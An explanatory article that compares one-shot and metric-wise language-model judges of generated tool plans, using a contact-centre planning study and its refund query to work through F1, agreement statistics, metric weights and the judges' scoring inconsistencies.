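# Language models as judges of generated plans: one-shot and metric-wise evaluators compared

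## What a generated plan is and how a language model grades one

A language model can handle a complicated request by first writing a plan, which is an ordered list of steps that each use a software tool to do part of the work. A model that does this is called a planner. Planners make mistakes, so developers often have another language model, the judge, grade the plan before any tool runs. The two main kinds of judge are one-shot and metric-wise evaluators. A one-shot evaluator calls the model once and gives the whole plan a single verdict. A metric-wise evaluator scores several named qualities of the plan, such as whether each step uses a suitable tool, then combines the scores with a formula.

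The two designs can rank the same planners differently. In *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026) ran both designs on plans from the same 14 planners. They did the work at Observe.AI, which makes software for contact centres, and each plan sets out how to answer a question a manager might ask about thousands of recorded customer conversations.

### The plan format

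In the Observe.AI format, step *k* of a plan is a triple (*t*, *p*, *D*), where *t* is a tool, *p* is an instruction to that tool in plain English, and *D* ⊆ {1, …, *k* − 1} is the set of earlier steps whose results step *k* needs. A placeholder in the step marks where an earlier result goes, so "(1)" stands for the output of step 1.

The dependency lists must contain no cycle. If step 2 needs the output of step 3 and step 3 needs the output of step 2, neither can start, and neither can any step that relies on them. Because *D* may hold only lower step numbers, a chain of dependencies always leads to earlier steps and can never return to the step where it began. Nathan and colleagues also run a small program that rejects any plan with a cycle before scoring. Without cycles, software can use the dependency lists to find steps that don't depend on each other and run them at the same time.

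The planners have three tools. T2S, short for text-to-SQL, turns an instruction into a database query and returns a summary of the result. It suits counts, trends and other facts stored in tables, including the "call driver", a standard category for the reason behind each contact. T2S cannot track a change within a conversation, such as a customer who starts angry and ends satisfied. Tracking such a change requires RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which searches the transcripts and answers from what it finds, though for broad questions it analyses only a sample of around 200 conversations. The third tool, called LLM, is a language model that merges or reformats the other tools' output. T2S and RAG overlap, and a planner has to identify when a question needs both.

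### The refund query

The running example is a query from the study: "What are customers most unhappy about in refund-related calls longer than 30 minutes?" A language model drafted a two-step plan. After automatic revision and a human correction, the plan had four steps, and annotators accepted it as the best answer to the query, which makes it the reference plan.

| Plan | Step | Tool | Instruction, in paraphrase | Depends on |
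|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 | T2S | Fetch the IDs of refund-related interactions over 30 minutes | none |
| Draft | 2 | RAG | Find what customers are most unhappy about | 1 |
| Reference | 1 | T2S | Fetch the IDs of refund-related calls over 30 minutes | none |
| Reference | 2 | RAG | Find what customers are most unhappy about | 1 |
| Reference | 3 | T2S | Find what customers are most unhappy about | 1 |
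| Reference | 4 | LLM | Combine the outputs of steps 2 and 3 to answer the query | 2, 3 |

The draft would probably run without an error and return a readable answer, so its faults could go unnoticed. "Interactions" in this database include chats and emails, but the query asks about calls. The draft also uses only the transcripts and omits the call-driver data, which the annotators considered relevant to customers' unhappiness. In the reference plan, steps 2 and 3 each depend only on step 1, so they can run in parallel, and step 4 runs after both.

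### Grading before running

The obvious way to test a plan is to run it, but that takes time and money. If an instruction to T2S covers too much at once, the resulting database query can exceed the time limit. The Observe.AI tools only read and summarise data. Other planners may have tools that send emails or delete files, and grading a plan after it runs can't reverse those actions.

A bad final answer also doesn't show where the fault lies, since the plan, the database query or the transcript search could each have caused it. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) similarly criticizes pass-or-fail measures of planning because they give every invalid plan the same result, whether one step is wrong or all of them are. A judge that reads the plan itself can identify the faulty step. Some researchers take care to judge the plan separately from its execution. In *Do LLM Agents Execute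 the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the judge of plan quality receives only the user's goal, the available tools and the initial plan, and its prompt forbids it to consider what happened when the agent acted.

Because of this separation, the judge misses whatever goes wrong only at run time, such as a well-formed database query that returns nothing. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a study of planning in a formal language, raises the deeper objection that a judge without proven superiority over the planner may be unable to solve the task itself, and so unable to tell a correct plan from a wrong one. This objection applies most strongly to reference-free judging, in which the judge sees the query and the plan but no reference plan. In reference-based judging, the judge is given a reference plan and mainly has to compare the two, though it still has to recognise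 when two differently worded steps do the same job.

In the Observe.AI study, the judge's prompt describes the plan format, gives the scoring rules and some worked examples, and then presents the candidate plan, which is the plan being graded. The judge writes its reasoning and then its scores. The one-shot evaluator ends with one of seven grades, from "Extremely Bad" to "Extremely Good". The metric-wise evaluator gives seven scores, which add up to a total out of 100. The refund draft gets "Good" from the one-shot evaluator and 79.5 points from the metric-wise evaluator.

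The name "one-shot" invites confusion. In most writing on language models, a one-shot prompt is a prompt with one worked example. Here the word describes the verdict: the judge returns one overall grade from one call, however many examples its prompt contains. Nor does the word mean scoring all the metrics in one prompt. A metric-wise evaluator can do that and still return a separate score for each quality, an arrangement called single-prompt scoring; with separate-prompt scoring, each quality gets its own call. (To add to the muddle, Nathan and colleagues also describe their planners as generating plans "one-shot", by which they mean without revision.)

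### The design of the Observe.AI study

The study uses 600 queries, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in the style of real customers' questions. Nathan and colleagues used 20 of them to build the prompts, 80 to tune the evaluators and check them against human annotators, and 500 to test the planners. Tuning and checking on the same 80 queries may make the evaluators' agreement with people look better than it would on new queries.

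The 14 planners come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. They range from a Llama model with one billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4, and all of them are at least a generation old by the end of 2026. Each planner generated plans with two different prompts. One contained example queries with finished plans, and the other contained plan lineages, in which a series of revisions improves a weak first draft until it matches the reference plan.

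Both evaluators used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, with the temperature set to zero to minimize random variation. Because the judge model was the same, any disagreement between the evaluators must come from something else, most plausibly from differences in the judge's task. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the planners, so it graded its own plans as well as those of other planners. The researchers repeated part of the grading with GPT-5 as a check.

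The study reports 500 test queries for its one-shot results, but those results may be based on only about 200. With 500 plans per planner, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2, yet the highest share of plans in the top two grades is 49.75%. That figure equals 98 out of 197, and nearly all the other overall one-shot percentages are also multiples of 1/197. With so few queries, small gaps between planners would be less meaningful than they look.

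### Precision, recall and agreement

To compare a candidate plan with a reference plan, a judge first decides which steps match. Precision is the share of the candidate's steps that appear in the reference plan. Recall is the share of the reference plan's steps that appear in the candidate. Take a candidate with five steps and a reference plan with eight, and suppose four steps match. Precision is 4/5, or 0.80, and recall is 4/8, or 0.50. The F1 score combines them:

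F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 0.62, slightly below the simple average of 0.65, because F1 penalises a gap between precision and recall. A plan cannot get a high F1 just by including only a few safe steps, or by including every step anyone might want.

Precision and recall depend on how steps are matched, which is often a judgement call. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies each step of a human-written plan by whether the generated plan matches it perfectly, matches it partially, splits it into finer steps, or omits it. Plain precision and recall treat each step as either matched or unmatched, so someone has to decide how to count a partial match or a split step.

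Researchers use the same measures to compare a judge's grades with people's. On the 80 validation queries, human annotators graded 12 plans "Very Good". The judge gave that grade to 14 plans, including 11 of those 12. For that grade, the judge's precision is 11/14 (0.79), its recall is 11/12 (0.92) and its F1 is 0.85. This F1 measures the quality of the judge, unlike the F1 over steps, which measures the quality of a plan.

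Raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two graders each sort 100 plans into acceptable and unacceptable. Each accepts 80, and they agree on 80 plans: 70 that both accept and 10 that both reject. Agreement of 80% sounds respectable. But two graders who each accepted 80% of plans at random would already agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

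κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For ordered grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a seven-grade scale, two grades that differ by one step get five sixths of full credit.

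Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similarly two judges order the same items. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. If one judge ranks five planners 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Spearman correlation ignores the size of the scores. Two judges can have a ρ of 1 even if one of them marks every plan 20 points lower.

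### Language-model judges since 2023

Both designs have precursors in 2023 work on grading summaries and chat answers. Before then, automatic grading mostly meant counting the words a text shared with a reference text, as the ROUGE metrics do. Such counts track human opinion poorly when a good answer can take many forms. Early results with language models, which were several generations behind current ones, were uneven. In *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023), ChatGPT set new records for agreement with human ratings on most aspects of one collection of summaries. On another, its Spearman correlation with human ratings was only 0.195, while a simple ROUGE count reached 0.498.

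*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), published the same spring, is the closest forerunner of metric-wise evaluation with separate prompts. It gave the model a definition of one quality at a time, such as coherence, to score from 1 to 5. The model first wrote its own list of evaluation steps, then followed them and filled in a score. Because models tended to repeat the same whole number, *G-EVAL* averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, a model that gives a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4 yields a score of 3.4. With GPT-4 as the judge, the scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method.

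The best-known test of single overall verdicts came a few months later, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six models answered 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, picked the better of two answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Counting ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference answer and in 3 of 20 with one, even though it had written the reference itself. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their verdicts combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number, and suggested that later work separate them.

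Later researchers trained models specifically for judging, such as JudgeLM and PandaLM, or gave the judge an explicit rubric, as Prometheus does. *FairJudge* (2026) reviews this work. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tested five models as judges of plans against human labels on 720 samples. The best, Gemini 3 Pro with access to reference answers, agreed with the human labels 92.22% of the time.

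## The one-shot evaluator: one grade for closeness to a reference plan

The one-shot evaluator in the Observe.AI study measures how close a candidate plan comes to the reference plan. The judge identifies the steps the two plans share, calculates precision, recall and F1 from those matches, checks the candidate for errors in form, and then chooses a grade. Nathan and colleagues published the prompt for these tasks without its tool descriptions and worked examples.

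### The prompt

The judge receives the query, the candidate plan and the reference plan, along with rules for the plan format. Besides step numbers such as "(2)", the rules allow three placeholders. "(query)" stands for the manager's original question, "(tool 2)" for the tool that step 2 uses, and "(sub-query 2)" for the instruction in step 2. A step with a missing or wrong placeholder would run without the data it needs.

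The judge then reports on the candidate plan under six headings, although the prompt mentions seven "evaluation dimensions". Precision, recall and F1 compare the candidate with the reference plan. The other three assess only the candidate: whether its format is correct, what share of its steps have the right dependencies, and what share have the right placeholders.

### When two steps match

Most of the grade depends on which steps the judge counts as matching. Nathan and colleagues count two steps as matching only if they have the same tool, format, placeholders and dependencies, and their instructions have the same meaning and intent, though the wording may differ.

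For example, step 2 of the refund reference plan asks RAG what customers are most unhappy about in the calls from step 1. A candidate step that asks RAG for the main causes of dissatisfaction in the same calls would match it. If the candidate step didn't depend on step 1, it would not match, because RAG would search every conversation. If it used T2S instead of RAG, it would match step 3 of the reference plan, which gives T2S the same instruction, rather than step 2.

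A step that combines two reference steps matches neither. In the prompt's example, one T2S step fetches interaction IDs by resolution status along with their call drivers, and another fetches only the IDs of resolved calls. The judge has to treat these as different steps.

Merging steps can therefore lower a plan's score a lot. Suppose a candidate combines two steps of a four-step reference plan and gets the other two right. Two of its three steps match, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 57%. The penalty makes sense for merged T2S steps that would time out, but it also applies to merged steps that a tool could handle, so a plan that would work can lose points.

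The published rules don't cover the opposite case, in which a planner splits one reference step into two. Neither half means the same as the whole, so presumably neither matches. This could matter a great deal for planners that write small steps. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, generated plans in ordinary English for tasks on websites averaged 5.5 steps, compared with 3.0 for the human-written plans. The generated plans matched 60.6% of the human steps perfectly, split another 29.5% into finer steps, and missed only 4.2%. Recall would be about 61% under the Observe.AI rule and about 90% under a rule that accepted splits.

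Step numbers can also make plans harder to compare. If a candidate opens with an unnecessary step, every later step moves down by one, and a step that should depend on step 1 now depends on step 2. That step does the same job, but its dependencies and placeholders are numbered differently from those in the reference plan. The published rules don't cover renumbering either, so the judge has to work out which steps correspond.

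The judge in *From Intent to Execution* (2026) compares plans more rigidly, matching the first step with the first, the second with the second, and so on. One extra step at the start could therefore misalign every later pair. The judge also checks separately whether the whole plan matches the reference. In one category of tasks, those using everyday services, 65% of plans matched as a whole, and on average about 80% of a plan's steps matched.

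### The model does its own counting

Nathan and colleagues leave both the matching and the arithmetic to the language model. The model can miscount, and the prompt mistakenly defines F1 in the same words as recall. Claude Sonnet 4 can very likely supply the usual F1 formula itself and may have used it despite the prompt. If it didn't, some grades would change considerably. For example, a candidate that contains all four steps of a reference plan plus four useless ones has a recall of 100% but an F1 of 67%.

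Other researchers give the model less to do. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests models on factual questions whose answers are lists, such as a singer's award-nominated songs. Software splits each answer into items and pairs each with a reference item by shared words, using no item twice. The judge only decides whether each pair agrees, and code computes the F1. Across 571 answers, these scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.956 with scores from human grading. When the judge graded a whole list at once, its grades agreed poorly with human grades because it tended to accept a list if most of it looked plausible.

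The one-shot evaluator also gives the judge everything at once, so it could have the same weakness, although its prompt asks the judge to compare individual steps. The *ListQA* method would need changes to work for plans, because shared words are a good guide to whether two song titles are the same, but two plan steps can share every word of their instructions and still use different tools, as steps 2 and 3 of the refund reference plan do.

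Code can also do the matching without a judge. One of the measures in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) compares steps by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The program pairs each reference step with the most similar unused candidate step, and any step left over in either plan scores zero. The count is repeatable, but similarity is a matter of degree. A step that fetches "interactions" would probably score as very similar to one that fetches "calls", even when the difference makes the answer wrong.

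A simple compromise would be to use the model to match steps and code to calculate the F1 score and the grade. Nathan and colleagues did part of this in another experiment, which compared two annotators' plans for the same query. They ran the one-shot evaluator twice, with each plan as the reference in turn, then averaged the two F1 scores and converted the average into a grade with fixed thresholds.

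### Format checks and the seven grades

A plan must be valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data. If it isn't, even because of one missing bracket, the judge must grade it "Extremely Bad", however good its steps are. The rule makes sense for a system that would feed the plan straight into other software, but it penalizes a typing error as severely as a useless plan.

A program called a parser normally checks JSON, accepting or rejecting text by fixed rules. A parser would reject the example plan in the judge's prompt, at least as printed, because its step numbers and tool calls lack the quotation marks that JSON requires. The judge must therefore be less strict than a parser to accept plans that look like the example.

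For plans that pass this check, the prompt gives a range of F1 scores for each grade. The right-hand column below applies those ranges to candidates for a query with a four-step reference plan.

| Grade | F1 | Example with a four-step reference plan |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely Good | above 95% | All four steps match, with nothing extra (100%) |
| Very Good | above 85% | All four match, plus one extra step (89%) |
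| Good | above 75% | All four match, plus two extra steps (80%) |
| Acceptable | above 60% | Three match and one is wrong (75%) |
| Bad | above 45% | Two match and two are wrong (50%) |
| Very Bad | above 30% | One matches, one is wrong and there are no others (33%) |
| Extremely Bad | 30% or below | One matches and three are wrong (25%) |

The examples are easy to check with a shorter version of the F1 formula. If *m* steps match, the candidate has *c* steps and the reference plan has *r*, then

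F1 = 2*m* / (*c* + *r*)

Of the 500 test queries, 358 have a reference plan of four steps or fewer, so F1 can usually take only a few values. A four-step candidate with a four-step reference plan can score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. One wrong step gives 75%, which just misses "Good" and lowers the plan by three grades. Adding an extra step to four correct ones lowers it by only one grade.

The A+ rate is the share of a planner's plans graded "Very Good" or "Extremely Good", the top two grades. *Observe.AI at ACL 2026*, a post on the company's website, calls this an "exact planning rate". That is too strong, because a plan can be "Very Good" with one extra step, or with three of the four reference steps and no others (an F1 of 86%).

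The thresholds are also less strict than they appear. Nathan and colleagues describe a direct conversion from F1 to a grade in the body of their paper, but the prompt presents the thresholds as guidelines and allows the final rating to be "subjective" as long as it reflects the six measures. The prompt gives no weights for format, dependencies or placeholders, so their effect on the grade depends on the judge.

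A judge's overall verdict may not follow from its own detailed scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a test in which researchers fitted a formula to predict each judge's overall verdicts from its scores on separate criteria. The formula explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Both models are old, and neither was a judge in the Observe.AI study.

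### The refund draft

The refund example shows that F1 and the grade can be only loosely linked. The two-step draft received a grade of "Good" and a score of 81.5. Nathan and colleagues don't publish the judge's step matches, but the paper includes both plans, so anyone can redo the calculation.

The result depends on whether the judge counts "interactions" in step 1 of the draft as a match for "calls". If it does, both draft steps match, so precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4. If it doesn't, only step 2 matches, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/4. The table also includes the grades for a judge that follows the prompt's faulty definition literally and uses recall as the F1.

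| Does step 1 match? | Precision | Recall | F1 | Grade from F1 | Grade if recall replaces F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100% | 50% | 67% | Acceptable | Bad |
| No | 50% | 25% | 33% | Very Bad | Extremely Bad |

The strict reading has better support in the study. Another prompt in the study, for the model that looks for faulty steps during revision, gives this mistake as an example of an incorrect instruction, where the query asks for calls but the step fetches all interactions. Step 2 counts as a match in both rows because its tool, instruction and dependency number are the same as in the reference plan, even though in the draft it would receive the wrong set of conversations from step 1. The match rule compares steps one at a time and doesn't account for an error in one step affecting the next.

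None of these calculations gives "Good", and no two-step plan can have an F1 of 81.5%. If both steps match, F1 is 100% with a two-step reference plan, 80% with a three-step one and 67% with a four-step one. The published table doesn't show which reference plan the judge used. A three-step one would explain the grade, though not the 81.5%, but every version of the refund plan in the paper has either two or four steps.

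The judge seems more likely to have rated the draft by overall impression. It may have raised the grade because the draft's format, dependencies and placeholders are all correct.

A second score from the same example suggests that the judge gave little weight to the difference between calls and interactions. After automatic revision, the plan had all four steps, but step 1 still contained the word "interactions", which a human annotator then corrected. The paper appears to report a score of 98 for the uncorrected version and 100 for the corrected one, both "Extremely Good". Under the strict rule, only three of the uncorrected version's four steps match, so its F1 is 75% and its grade should be "Acceptable".

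One example can't show how often this happens, but it is enough reason not to treat a published one-shot score as an F1 or to assume that the grade came from the thresholds.

### Agreement with people

Nathan and colleagues compared the judge's grades with human grades on 80 plans, one for each validation query. Each plan was the second-to-last version in a plan lineage, and the final version was the reference plan. Two annotators independently graded how close each plan came to the reference, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements.

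Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same grade as the people on 73 of the 80 plans, or 91%. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven grades with each grade counted equally, was 0.92. GPT-5 matched the people on 72 plans and had a macro F1 of 0.88. Its macro F1 was noticeably lower despite only one fewer match because it did worst on the rarest grade, "Very Bad", which counts as much as any other in the average. People gave that grade to seven plans and GPT-5 gave it to eight, but they agreed on only five. The published counts cover only exact matches, so we can't tell from them whether the remaining grades were close.

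The two annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.74, and the study reports their raw agreement as 86.4%. On these figures, the judge agreed with the final human grades more often than the annotators agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a person, because the final grades included the senior annotator's corrections and the researchers had tuned the judge on the same 80 queries. The results section nevertheless calls those queries "held-out", a term for data not used during development.

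A fresh set of queries would fix that problem, but not the more basic one that the annotators followed the same rules as the judge. Their guidelines required them to estimate the precision, recall and F1 of the steps, check the format and apply the same seven thresholds. High agreement therefore shows that the model can follow the rubric much as trained people do, not that the rubric measures the quality of a plan. If a planner merges two steps in a way that would still work, the annotators and the judge should all mark the plan down, and so agree with each other.

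*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) supports this reading with evidence from other rubrics, including one for learners' essays. The judges came closest to human raters where a rubric described something visible in the text, and fell short where a level seemed to depend on a convention the judges lacked, such as the raters' practice of grading an essay relative to those of other learners. Agreement on an ordered scale thus partly measures whether the judge has the raters' conventions. In the Observe.AI study, the judge's prompt included the most important ones.

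The human grades show why closeness to a reference plan is an awkward measure of quality. People graded 32 of the 80 plans "Bad" or worse, although each was only one revision away from the reference plan. A single revision can change a lot: in the refund example, the last revision turned two steps into four, so the previous version had an F1 of only 67%. A low grade may therefore mean either that a plan is hopeless or that it needs one more edit.

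## The metric-wise evaluator: seven scores and a weighted sum

The metric-wise evaluator in the Observe.AI study scores each of its seven metrics with a separate prompt. Nathan and colleagues set a maximum of 10, 15 or 20 points for each metric.

### The seven metrics

The first four metrics in the table are together worth 70 points and measure what the study calls effectiveness, meaning whether the plan would work and answer the query. The other three are together worth 30 points and measure efficiency. In "tool-prompt alignment", "prompt" means the instruction in a plan step, not the judge's prompt.

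| Metric | Points | What costs points | What the judge receives besides the candidate plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-prompt alignment | 20 | A step asks its tool for something the tool can't do | Reference plan, tool descriptions |
| Format | 20 | The plan isn't valid JSON, or a placeholder is missing or malformed | Nothing |
| Step executability | 15 | A step asks for too much at once | Reference plan |
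| Query adherence | 15 | The plan wouldn't fully answer the query even if every step worked | Query, reference plan |
| Dependencies | 10 | A step's dependency list omits a step it needs or includes one it doesn't | Nothing |
| Redundancy | 10 | A T2S step repeats an earlier filter, or the final step makes no use of a step's output | Nothing |
| Tool-usage completeness | 10 | The plan uses only one of T2S and RAG where the reference plan uses both for the same task | Reference plan, tool descriptions |

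Six of the metrics score the share of steps without a violation. If a plan has *n* steps and the judge finds *v* violations, then

score = maximum points × (*n* − *v*) / *n*

A plan with one misassigned tool loses 5 of the 20 points for alignment if it has four steps, but only 2 if it has ten, so the same fault lowers the score less in a longer plan. The judge scores query adherence for the plan as a whole, giving 0 if the plan is irrelevant to the query, 0.5 if it answers part of it and 1 if it answers all of it. The evaluator multiplies that number by 15.

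The prompts are designed to keep the metrics separate. For step executability, the judge must assume that each tool can do the kind of work requested, and consider only whether the request is too complex. A RAG step may ask only one thing. A T2S step fails if it contains more than three "trigger" phrases, such as the names of call drivers or quality scores, because each one complicates the database query. For query adherence, the judge must ignore the format and the choice of tools, and assume that every instruction produces an ideal result.

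Some faults still count twice. According to the paper's appendix, a missing placeholder breaks the rules for both format and dependencies, so a four-step plan would lose 5 points and 2.5 points, respectively. This conflicts with the published prompt for dependencies, which restricts the judge to the dependency lists. Under the format prompt, the judge also subtracts the number of violations rather than the number of faulty steps, so a step with two errors could lose points for each.

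### What the judge can and can't see

Nathan and colleagues describe all seven metrics as reference-based, but the published prompts for format, dependencies and redundancy give the judge only the candidate plan, which makes those three reference-free. The study reports slightly different results for these three metrics with and without a reference plan, so another version of the prompts may exist.

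The reference plan may have little effect on the score even when the judge has it. The alignment and executability prompts include the plan, but their rules never explain how to use it. The query adherence prompt is inconsistent. According to its opening, the judge will receive the reference plan, but its description of the input lists only the query and the candidate plan.

Query adherence is the only metric for which the judge is given the query. A judge that has only the refund draft can't detect that step 1 should fetch calls, because a T2S step can reasonably fetch interactions. A plan that misreads the query therefore loses points mostly on this one metric, which is worth 15 points.

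Tool-usage completeness depends entirely on the reference plan, where the judge looks for two steps that give the same instruction to different tools, as steps 2 and 3 of the refund reference plan do. It is a violation if the candidate contains only one of these steps. The candidate loses nothing if it contains both or neither.

A planner can thus score better on this metric by leaving out a task than by doing half of it. This is partly reasonable, because query adherence should penalize the missing task, but it makes the completeness score hard to interpret alone. When the planners' prompts contained no lineages, the Llama model with one billion parameters had the highest average completeness score (8.84 out of 10) but the lowest total of all 14 planners (56.79). The Llama model with three billion parameters came second on completeness, with 8.54. The published averages don't show how often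 these planners benefited from the rule by omitting both steps.

### How the researchers chose the weights

The maximum points are the weights in a weighted sum. If *s*ₘ(*P*) is plan *P*'s score on metric *m*, expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1, and *w*ₘ is that metric's weight, the total is

*S*(*P*) = Σ *w*ₘ *s*ₘ(*P*)

Nathan and colleagues wanted weights under which better plans get higher totals. For each of the 80 validation queries, they took the last three plans in the lineage: the reference plan, the version before it and the version before that. They assumed that each revision had improved the plan, though not necessarily on every metric. They then wrote the choice of weights as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear:

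maximize γ, subject to

- *S*(best) − *S*(second-best) ≥ γ for every query
- *S*(second-best) − *S*(third-best) ≥ γ for every query
- the four effectiveness weights add up to 70
- the three efficiency weights add up to 30
- no weight is negative

Here γ is the smallest gap between neighbouring plans anywhere in the data. Maximizing it pushes the plans in the most difficult pair as far apart as possible. The researchers chose the 70:30 split in advance, and the program has to keep it.

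A toy example with two metrics and a budget of 100 points shows how this works. Suppose that three versions of a four-step plan have these scores:

| Plan | Alignment | Executability | Total with weights 50 and 50 | Total with weights 60 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Second-best | 1 | 0.5 | 75 | 80 |
| Third-best | 0.5 | 0.75 | 62.5 | 60 |

Let *a* be the weight for alignment and *e* the weight for executability. The gap between the best and second-best plans is 0.5*e*. The gap between the second-best and third-best is 0.5*a* − 0.25*e*, because the third-best plan has the better executability score. Raising *e* widens the first gap and narrows the second, so the smaller gap is largest when the two are equal. With *a* + *e* = 100, both gaps are 20 points at *a* = 60 and *e* = 40. With equal weights, the smaller gap is 12.5 points.

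The method handles ties poorly. If one query's two best plans have identical scores on all seven metrics, their gap is zero under any weights, so γ can't exceed zero for the whole data set. All sets of weights that keep every lineage in order are then equally good solutions to the program. Such ties do occur; for example, the metric-wise evaluator appears to have given the refund plan 100 both before and after its last correction.

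In practice, the researchers used a simpler procedure. They tried many combinations of weights, in steps of 2% of each group's budget, and kept the one that put the most pairs of plans in the right order. They used the median gap to break ties, then rounded the result.

The paper doesn't give the weights before rounding, and the final weights show little sign of having been learned. They match the most equal split possible in multiples of five. Seventy points divided equally among the four effectiveness metrics would be 17.5 each, so the closest split is 20, 20, 15 and 15. Thirty points among the other three metrics is 10 each. The only visible effect of the data is which two effectiveness metrics get 20 points and which two get 15.

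### How much the weights matter

Nathan and colleagues tested whether other weights would change the ranking of planners. They recalculated the totals with equal weights for all seven metrics, then with ten random sets of weights that kept the 70:30 split. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each new ranking and the original one.

| Weights | Planner prompts with lineages | Planner prompts without lineages |
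|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Random, highest | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Random, median | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Random, lowest | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The ranking is fairly stable, except under the least favourable random weights. It is less stable without lineages, probably because the planners' totals are close. Seven of the 14 have totals between 82.06 and 83.33, so a small change in the weights can reorder them. With equal weights, Claude 3.5 Haiku rises from seventh to third and GPT-4o falls from second to fifth. Differences of a point or less between planners therefore mean very little.

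The equal-weight totals also don't match the published metric scores. For GPT-4o with lineages, averaging the seven scores as shares of their maximums gives 82.5, but the study reports 74.37. Multiplying the completeness score by 41/197 before averaging gives the reported figure, and the same fraction reproduces every other planner's total to within a tenth of a point. The likely explanation is a rule in another appendix that marks completeness "NA" (not applicable) when no part of a query needs both T2S and RAG. If 41 of about 197 queries had such a part, the main results would average completeness over those 41, while the sensitivity test would count the other queries as zeros. The judge's prompt instead awards full marks for completeness when the reference plan contains no such pair.

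Correcting for this helps the researchers' case. Applying equal weights to the published averages gives correlations of 0.97 with lineages and 0.95 without. But it also means that 10 of the 100 points in each planner's total probably come from only about 41 queries.

Work on other rubrics also suggests that the choice of weights has a small effect. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed and changed only how the scores were weighted and combined. No method was consistently better, and with Llama 3.1 405B a more elaborate weighting scheme raised accuracy by 0.27 percentage points. The design of the criteria mattered more. A ranking that stays the same under different weights is not evidence that the seven scores are correct, because every set of weights uses the same scores.

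### The refund draft, metric by metric

The two-step refund draft received 79.5 points. The table compares its published scores with the values possible for a two-step plan and with scores assigned by hand under the published rules.

| Metric | Published score | Possible for two steps | Scored by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-prompt alignment | 15 | 0, 10 or 20 | 20 |
| Format | 20 | 0, 10 or 20 | 20 |
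| Step executability | 7.5 | 0, 7.5 or 15 | 15 |
| Query adherence | 12 | 0, 7.5 or 15 | 7.5 |
| Dependencies | 10 | 0, 5 or 10 | 10 |
| Redundancy | 10 | 0, 5 or 10 | 10 |
| Tool-usage completeness | 5 | 0, 5 or 10 | 5 |
| Total | 79.5 | | 87.5 |

The completeness score follows the rules exactly. The draft contains only one of the two paired steps, so it has one violation in two steps and gets half the points.

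Two of the other scores are impossible under the rules. A score of 15 out of 20 for alignment would mean that one and a half of the two steps passed. A score of 12 out of 15 for query adherence is 0.8, but the appendix allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. The prompt lists these values only as "some possible scores", which may explain the 0.8. The alignment score has no similar explanation, and both steps seem to suit their tools, since T2S filters calls by driver and duration and RAG retrieves what customers said.

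The executability score of 7.5 is possible, but it implies that one step is too complex. During revision, GPT-4o and a human annotator each checked the same two steps for faults, including excessive complexity, and neither reported that a step was too complex.

The scores for the revised plan raise further doubts. Automatic revision left the first two steps unchanged and added two more, and the paper appears to report full marks for the revised plan on every metric. If so, the same two steps lost 12.5 points for alignment and executability in the draft but none in the revised plan. Query adherence also rose to 15, although step 1 still fetched interactions instead of calls.

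Judges depart from their rubrics in other settings too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) documents judges that overlook a stated requirement or add one of their own. In one case, the rubric required the answer to describe GitHub's filter for matches with public code. The answer did so, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not calling the filter a necessary safeguard. Separate scores at least make such departures visible. A reader can see that 15 out of 20 is impossible for two steps, but couldn't detect that error from a total of 79.5 alone.

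### Good scores can make up for a fatal fault

In a weighted sum, a high score on one metric compensates for a low score on another. A fault lowers the total only through the metrics it affects, even if it makes the whole plan useless.

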